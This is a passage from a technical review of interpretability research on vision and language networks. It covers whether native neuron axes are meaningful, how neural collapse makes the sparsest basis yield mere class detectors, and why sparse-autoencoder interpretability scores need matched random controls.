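Klindt and colleagues also clustered the activations and used the cluster centres as directions. These directions scored higher than the units, even in an untrained network. Training changed what the directions responded to, from simple properties such as colour towards the class of the image. Some coherent directions therefore seem to come from the images even when the weights are random, but those directions do not have to coincide with units.

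Comparisons with the brain also provide evidence, because the brain does not learn with Adam. De Varda and colleagues matched the units of 12 language models to voxels, small volumes of brain tissue measured by a scanner, while people read sentences. A full random rotation of the models lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for every model in both. If outliers do not explain the drop, some of the directions that brains and models share probably come from language itself. However, the correlations are very small, and each voxel combines the activity of many neurons.

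A stronger claim is that hard tasks force networks to share axes. The argument is that fewer networks can solve a hard task than an easy one, so separately trained networks should become more alike as the task gets harder. This would determine the axes, as well as the information the networks represent, only if the solutions depend on operations that act on single coordinates, because otherwise every solution has rotated copies that work equally well.

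*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives evidence against the claim, at least for the residual stream. Oskin trained 12-layer language models the size of GPT-2 Small to predict the next word, then aligned the output directions of two models that differed only in their random seed. After alignment, the models' directions for the same concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. This alone does not rule out alignment with the native axes, because a concept could have its own axis in both models, but a different axis in each.

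In a more informative experiment, Oskin drew a basis at random before training and added a loss term that pushes activations in the earlier layers to be uncorrelated along its axes. The models adopted the basis, and their performance on later tests did not change. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations into the models, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality on average. The averages leave out runs that failed to converge, and uncorrelated coordinates need not be meaningful. Still, even a task as hard as predicting the next word did not determine the basis of these layers. A layer of ReLUs could behave differently, because rotating its inputs is not generally equivalent to rotating its outputs.

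### Crossing activation functions with optimisers

To separate these explanations, one could train classifiers with every combination of activation function and optimiser and give them all the same rotation test.

| | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic activation | No preference for the native axes | Any preference comes from the optimiser |
| Elementwise activation | Any preference comes from the activation function | Both can contribute |

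The symmetry argument predicts no preference in the top left cell. Any preference there must have another source, such as batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. Network Dissection could measure the preference as the percentage of distinct concept detectors that a random rotation removes. A percentage is better than a count because isotropic networks may learn worse features overall, and Bird does not claim that isotropic tanh gives good accuracy. Repeating the experiment with 10 and 1,000 classes would test whether a harder task strengthens the preference.

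A sharper test would give the two causes different axes within one network. The activation function could act along one random basis, as in Bird's rotated tanh, while Adam computes its running averages in another, as in OrthoAdam. Researchers could then count concept detectors along both bases and, as a control, along the native axes.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Bird varies the activation function in autoencoders and measures where activations gather, but gives only a few hand-picked examples of meaning. The OrthoAdam experiment varies the optimiser's basis in transformers and measures outliers. Running Network Dissection on image classifiers trained with the two methods would connect both results to the concept detectors that first made the native axes look meaningful.

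## Whether the sparsest basis is an interpretable one

A search for the sparsest basis can succeed whether or not the network prefers its own axes, but it also relies on the assumption that people can name the axes of a basis in which few coordinates are active. The main reason to doubt this is how a classifier's features change late in training.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They used three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet, each with the same number of images per class. Four changes appeared together in the last layer, a combination they call neural collapse. The features of each class gathered around their mean. The class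 means, once centred by subtracting the average of all features, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. Each class's weight vector came to point in the same direction as its centred mean. Finally, the classifier came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's features.

For C classes, the cosine between any two centred class means approached −1/(C − 1), the widest separation that C equally spaced vectors can have. Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of this geometry, although only the final decision rule becomes simple.

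### Ten classes, ten axes

If the collapse is complete for ten classes and their centred means m₁ to m₁₀ are scaled to length 1, each pair of means has a dot product of −1/9. The squared length of their sum is 10 + 90 × (−1/9) = 0, so the ten vectors add up to zero and span only nine dimensions.

Now add to every feature vector an offset v that is perpendicular to all nine dimensions and has length 1/3. The dot product of two class means becomes

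(m_c + v)·(m_c′ + v) = −1/9 + 1/9 = 0.

The ten means are now perpendicular, so a rotation can place each on its own axis. Every training image then has exactly one non-zero coordinate, the fewest any basis allows. In a 512-dimensional space, the coordinates on the 502 axes without a mean are zero for every training image.

The decision layer becomes just as sparse. The class weights point along the centred means, so the offset does not change any logit. In the new basis, each class has weights proportional to 0.9 on its own axis and −0.1 on each of the other nine. Adding 0.1 to every weight, in the same units, makes the negative weights zero without changing the probabilities, so each class keeps one non-zero weight. This basis is the sparsest possible by both definitions, and all ten axes are class detectors.

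The offset matters more than it may seem. The table compares the class axes with a basis of contrasts. The first axis in this basis separates class 1 from class 2, the second separates class 3 from classes 1 and 2, and so on. A tenth axis represents the offset.

| Length of the offset | Cosine between two class means | Average L1 length, class axes | Average L1 length, contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
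| 0 | −0.11 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 3.16 | 2.68 |

With no offset or a large one, the contrasts are sparser than the class detectors but no more informative. The order of the classes is arbitrary, and collapsed features depend only on the label, so rotating them cannot restore the other information that training removed.

### Collapse in layers with ReLUs

Theory suggests that ReLU networks supply the right offset themselves. Most proofs of neural collapse treat the features as free variables and solve for the values that minimise the loss. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) adds a ReLU to such a model. If the ReLU leaves the sum of the feature matrix's singular values unchanged, the features that minimise the loss collapse to class means that are non-negative and perpendicular before any centring. *Beyond Unconstrained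 Features* (2024) derives the same geometry when the features are constrained only to be non-negative, the classes are balanced, and the loss is either squared error or cross-entropy.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, drop the assumption that the features are free. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained from very small starting weights by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their main assumption about the data is that two inputs have a positive dot product if they share a label and a negative one otherwise. They call this assumption strong, and raw photographs rarely come close to satisfying it. Under this and some further conditions, the features of each class end up along a single direction, and the directions of different classes are non-negative and perpendicular to each other. If the class means are also equally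 long, subtracting the global mean from them gives the geometry that Papyan and colleagues measured.

In this version of collapse, the class determines everything about an image's features except their length. Min and colleagues show that this length measures how far the input lies along the direction that best separates its class. A reader could therefore learn from an axis how strongly an image resembles a typical jellyfish, but not which parts of the image the network used.

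Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so every unit in a fully collapsed ReLU layer is a class detector or silent before any rotation. If 512 units divide equally among ten classes, about 51 fire for each class. If those units fire equally strongly, the L1 length of an image's features is about seven times their L2 length. A search for the sparsest rotation would merge each class's 51 units into one axis, which would make the features much sparser without revealing anything new about the network.

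### What survives within a class

Real networks collapse to very different degrees. Using measurements by Papyan and colleagues, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. A ratio above 1 means that images of the same class differ more than the class means do along a typical direction separating the classes. Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random crops and other alterations of the images), which makes it easier for a network to fit each training image exactly.

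In ordinary training, the collapse may not happen. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the same kind of ratio in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, and in a language model trained on two collections of text. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. This agrees with Darbinyan and colleagues, who could still separate the background from the bird in features of a pretrained ResNet-50.

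Collapse on the training images also does not guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set but not on the test images. Held-out images are therefore better for collecting features for a basis search, because more of the variation within classes remains.

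The usual ratio also leaves out part of the variation, because it compares the two kinds only along directions in which the class means differ. With ten classes and 512 features, there are nine such directions, so the ratio can reach zero while images of one class still differ along the other 503.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the leftover variation has any structure. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 using only the five merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters by the standard measures, but the two original classes within each cluster still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

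To measure this, they reduced the features in each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, a nonlinear mapping method, and split each map into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the full features to predict the ten groups. It reached 93 percent accuracy on the original ten classes of the test set, about the same as the architecture achieves when trained with all ten labels. The network had thus kept airplanes apart from dogs even though its training labels did not distinguish them. Because the final classifier was linear, the feature space must contain directions that separate them.

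A search for sparsity may still miss those directions, because the differences within a class are small. Suppose every image in the merged class has a coordinate of 1 on the class axis, and airplanes and dogs have 0.05 and −0.05 on another. Spreading the class coordinate evenly over ten axes would raise the L1 norm by 2.16, while spreading the smaller one would raise it by 0.11. Isolating the label therefore lowers the norm 20 times as much as separating airplanes from dogs, which is the distinction a reader would want to see. Whitening the features first, as ICA does, removes this imbalance but amplifies noise along with structure.

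Yang and colleagues also found that the features reflected the structure of the images earlier in training than the structure of the labels. When they randomly split each of the ten classes into two labels, the features first formed ten clusters, one for each real class, and only later formed 20. Meaningful axes may therefore be easier to find in an earlier checkpoint than in the final one.

The number of classes also matters, because a thousand classes can reach the fully collapsed arrangement only if the feature space has at least 999 dimensions, which is more than ResNet18 has. Models such as SLDD and QPM are designed to have too few dimensions as well. The risk of finding class detectors is greatest in a wide network trained for a long time on a few easy classes.

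### Making a code sparser and measuring the result

The argument from collapse shows that the sparsest basis can fail to be interpretable, but not how often it does. A more direct test is to vary sparsity, hold the network fixed, and measure interpretability. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) did this in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, training TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on features from CLIP, SigLIP2 (a similar model) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each SAE kept k = 32, 64 or 128 latents per image.

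They also added two penalties, each in a separate set of runs. Both apply to the activations before the SAE discards all but the top k. The off-support penalty is the L1 norm of the discarded activations, and it discourages weak responses from latents outside an image's top k. The ratio penalty is the L1 norm of the activations divided by their L2 norm. For n equal activations the ratio is √n, so reducing it concentrates the code on fewer latents. Both penalties cover only latents that are in the top k for at least one image in the current batch, because penalising the rest would switch many of them off permanently.

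Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, asks whether a latent responds to images that resemble one another. For latent j it is

MS_j = Σ a_i a_i′ s_ii′ / Σ a_i a_i′,

where both sums run over all pairs of images, a_i is the latent's activation for image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_ii′ is the cosine similarity of the two images' features. They also calculated class purity, the share of the images activating a latent that belong to its most common class. The table gives averages for the supervised transformer on ImageNet.

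| | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity, no penalty | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.155 |
| Monosemanticity, ratio penalty | 0.414 | 0.289 | 0.164 |
| Monosemanticity, off-support penalty | 0.474 | 0.309 | 0.193 |
| Class purity, no penalty | 0.244 | 0.127 | 0.065 |
| Class purity, off-support penalty | 0.384 | 0.174 | 0.079 |

Sparser codes scored higher on monosemanticity. Without a penalty, the score rose each time k fell, for all three models and on both image collections. The off-support penalty raised it further in all 18 settings, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. SAEs trained on ImageNet kept most of the gains when tested on the other collection, Open Images.

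The ratio penalty made the code more concentrated and changed the activations much more than the off-support penalty did, but its monosemanticity was lower in every setting. The off-support penalty barely changed the k activations that the SAE keeps. It seems to help by making each latent more selective across images, not by using fewer latents per image. A basis search that minimises the L1 length of each feature vector directly rewards sparsity within each image, but only indirectly rewards selectivity across images.

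There are also two reasons to be cautious about the scores. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise monosemanticity on validation images, so an increase in that score partly results from that choice. They also measured how similar images are using the same model whose features the SAE describes. In a classifier, images of one class have similar features, so a class detector gets a high score.

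Class purity rises as k falls partly because each latent fires for fewer images, and this could explain much of the apparent effect of k. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. At k = 32, a latent is active on average for at most 50,000 × 32 / 8,192 ≈ 195 images. A latent active for exactly 195 images can have a purity of at most 50/195, or 0.256. The corresponding limits for k = 64 and k = 128 are 0.128 and 0.064. The purities without a penalty, 0.244, 0.127 and 0.065, are close to these limits. Latents that fire more rarely can exceed the limits, so the average can too.

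Class purity is also a poor sign that a latent has a useful meaning. A latent for wheels that is equally active for 20 kinds of vehicle has a purity of 0.05, while a latent that merely duplicates one class label has a purity of 1. The supervised transformer, whose training favours class detectors, showed the largest gains from the off-support penalty in both purity and monosemanticity. These gains may partly reflect latents becoming more like the class labels.

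### Ratings of units and of mixed directions

Ratings by people avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive and mostly cover native units. Klindt and colleagues built an automated substitute for human ratings and checked it against an earlier experiment that had cost $12,000. In that experiment, people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The automated method picks the new image with the closest match among the nine strongly activating images, as measured by another image network.

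The substitute's choices agreed with people's in the early layers of a ResNet50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The agreement was weaker in later layers, and people had rated only single units. The substitute's scores for rotated axes and SAE latents are therefore extrapolations, and they have little support at the layer that a classifier reads. For this reason, Klindt and colleagues did most of their analysis on an early layer.

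Researchers trained SAEs with different numbers of latents and different L1 penalties. The SAE directions scored higher than the units on the similarity of their top five images. The score varied with the strength of the penalty in a way that closely resembled earlier results on artificial data, where researchers had planted the features and could measure how well an SAE recovered them. This is some of the better evidence that a suitable amount of sparsity leads to real features.

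K-means clustering did better still, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best SAE, in arbitrary units. Clustering assigns each image to one group, which makes it the sparsest code possible. But it gathers similar images by design, so a score based on five similar images is likely to favour it.

Klindt and colleagues also tested rotated axes by standardising the activations of two units and adding them, which gives the direction halfway between the two axes. They then compared each combination's score with that of the better unit. Most combinations scored lower, as expected if native axes carry meaning, but many scored higher, including some pairs of units whose activations were uncorrelated. The units that were already easiest to interpret gained least. With 256 units there are 32,640 pairs, so chance alone would produce some large improvements, but the pattern suggests that a rotation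 should leave some units unchanged and mix others.

### Scores for random codes

A high interpretability score is weak evidence for a basis if sparse codes look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. Automated scores for written explanations of the latents could come close to those for a fully trained model. One possible reason is that the inputs are already sparse, since any given word is rare in a text, and a random network can preserve or even amplify this sparsity. A latent for such a word has a clear meaning but isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

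Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. In three baselines, they constrained either the directions or the activation patterns of the latents to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts with a probe on a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

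Image models show a similar problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used annotated photographs of birds and everyday scenes to compare trained SAEs on CLIP features with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Of the measures it tested, only two versions of a matching score and TAPAScore, which fell almost to zero for the controls, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls. The average monosemanticity score did not, although its inventors had designed it for single latents rather than whole SAEs.

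A good image model already places similar images close together, which is why an untrained SAE can score well and why random directions looked coherent to Szegedy and colleagues. The comparison between penalties still holds because Jacquier and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same features. But an SAE's score is informative only relative to a matched control.

Using an untrained network as a control removes the contribution of the images. But training shifted Klindt and colleagues' cluster directions towards the class label, so what remains after this control may be mostly class detectors.

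### What the measures reward

The measures in use disagree most about class detectors.

| Measure | What it requires | Score of a perfect class detector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labelled detectors | A list of concepts with marked images | Counts if the list contains the class |
| Monosemanticity | An image model to judge similarity | High |
| Class purity | Class labels | 1, the maximum |
| SEPIN | An estimate of information, but no names | 0 if features have collapsed and every class has a detector |
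| Human choice between two images | People, and images to show them | High |

The number of labelled detectors depends on which concepts are on the label list. A scene classifier looks better when the list includes scenes, and the scene and action detectors that UIBE gained from its classifier loss count as progress by this measure.

SEPIN, the measure of separate information that Wang and colleagues used, can be computed without a list of known factors. If ten class detectors cover ten collapsed classes, exactly one is active for each image, so any nine determine the tenth and none adds information beyond the others. Three independent yes-or-no properties would add one bit each. The class detectors that collapse produces therefore get a low SEPIN. But an axis that records random pixel noise that no other axis records also adds information, so a high SEPIN shows that the axes are separate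 but not that a person could name them.

Human ratings depend on which images people see. If a rater sees only the images that activate a class detector most strongly, the task is trivial. When Klindt and colleagues drew images from the middle of a direction's range, their automated version of the task became harder for both units and clusters. Jacquier and colleagues inspected the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest images that activated a latent. In their examples, the images stayed coherent down to the weakest for latents trained with the off-support penalty, but became mixed for latents trained without it. They checked a few latents by eye, but they included the weaker activations that most ratings leave out.

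### A test that class detectors cannot pass

A fair test of sparsity would compare rotations of the same features, which keeps the number of axes and the information in them constant. Researchers could rotate the features step by step from the native axes to the sparsest basis and score the interpretability of the axes at each step, in both a trained classifier and an untrained copy. They could then repeat the scoring on images from one class at a time, which would leave a class detector with little to distinguish.

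The results would favour sparsity if the scores rose as the basis became sparser in the trained network, rose less in the untrained one, and still rose within classes. They would count against it if both networks improved equally, if the gain vanished within classes, or if some less sparse rotation consistently scored better.

The merged classes of Yang and colleagues allow a particularly clean test. Their network was trained without labels that distinguish airplanes from dogs, but its features still distinguish them. If the sparsest rotation gave that distinction its own axis, sparsity would have revealed structure that was absent from the training labels. If the rotation instead produced five axes for the five merged classes and spread the distinction over the rest, a reader who trusted the sparsest basis would miss it, even though a linear classifier can recover it with 93 percent accuracy.
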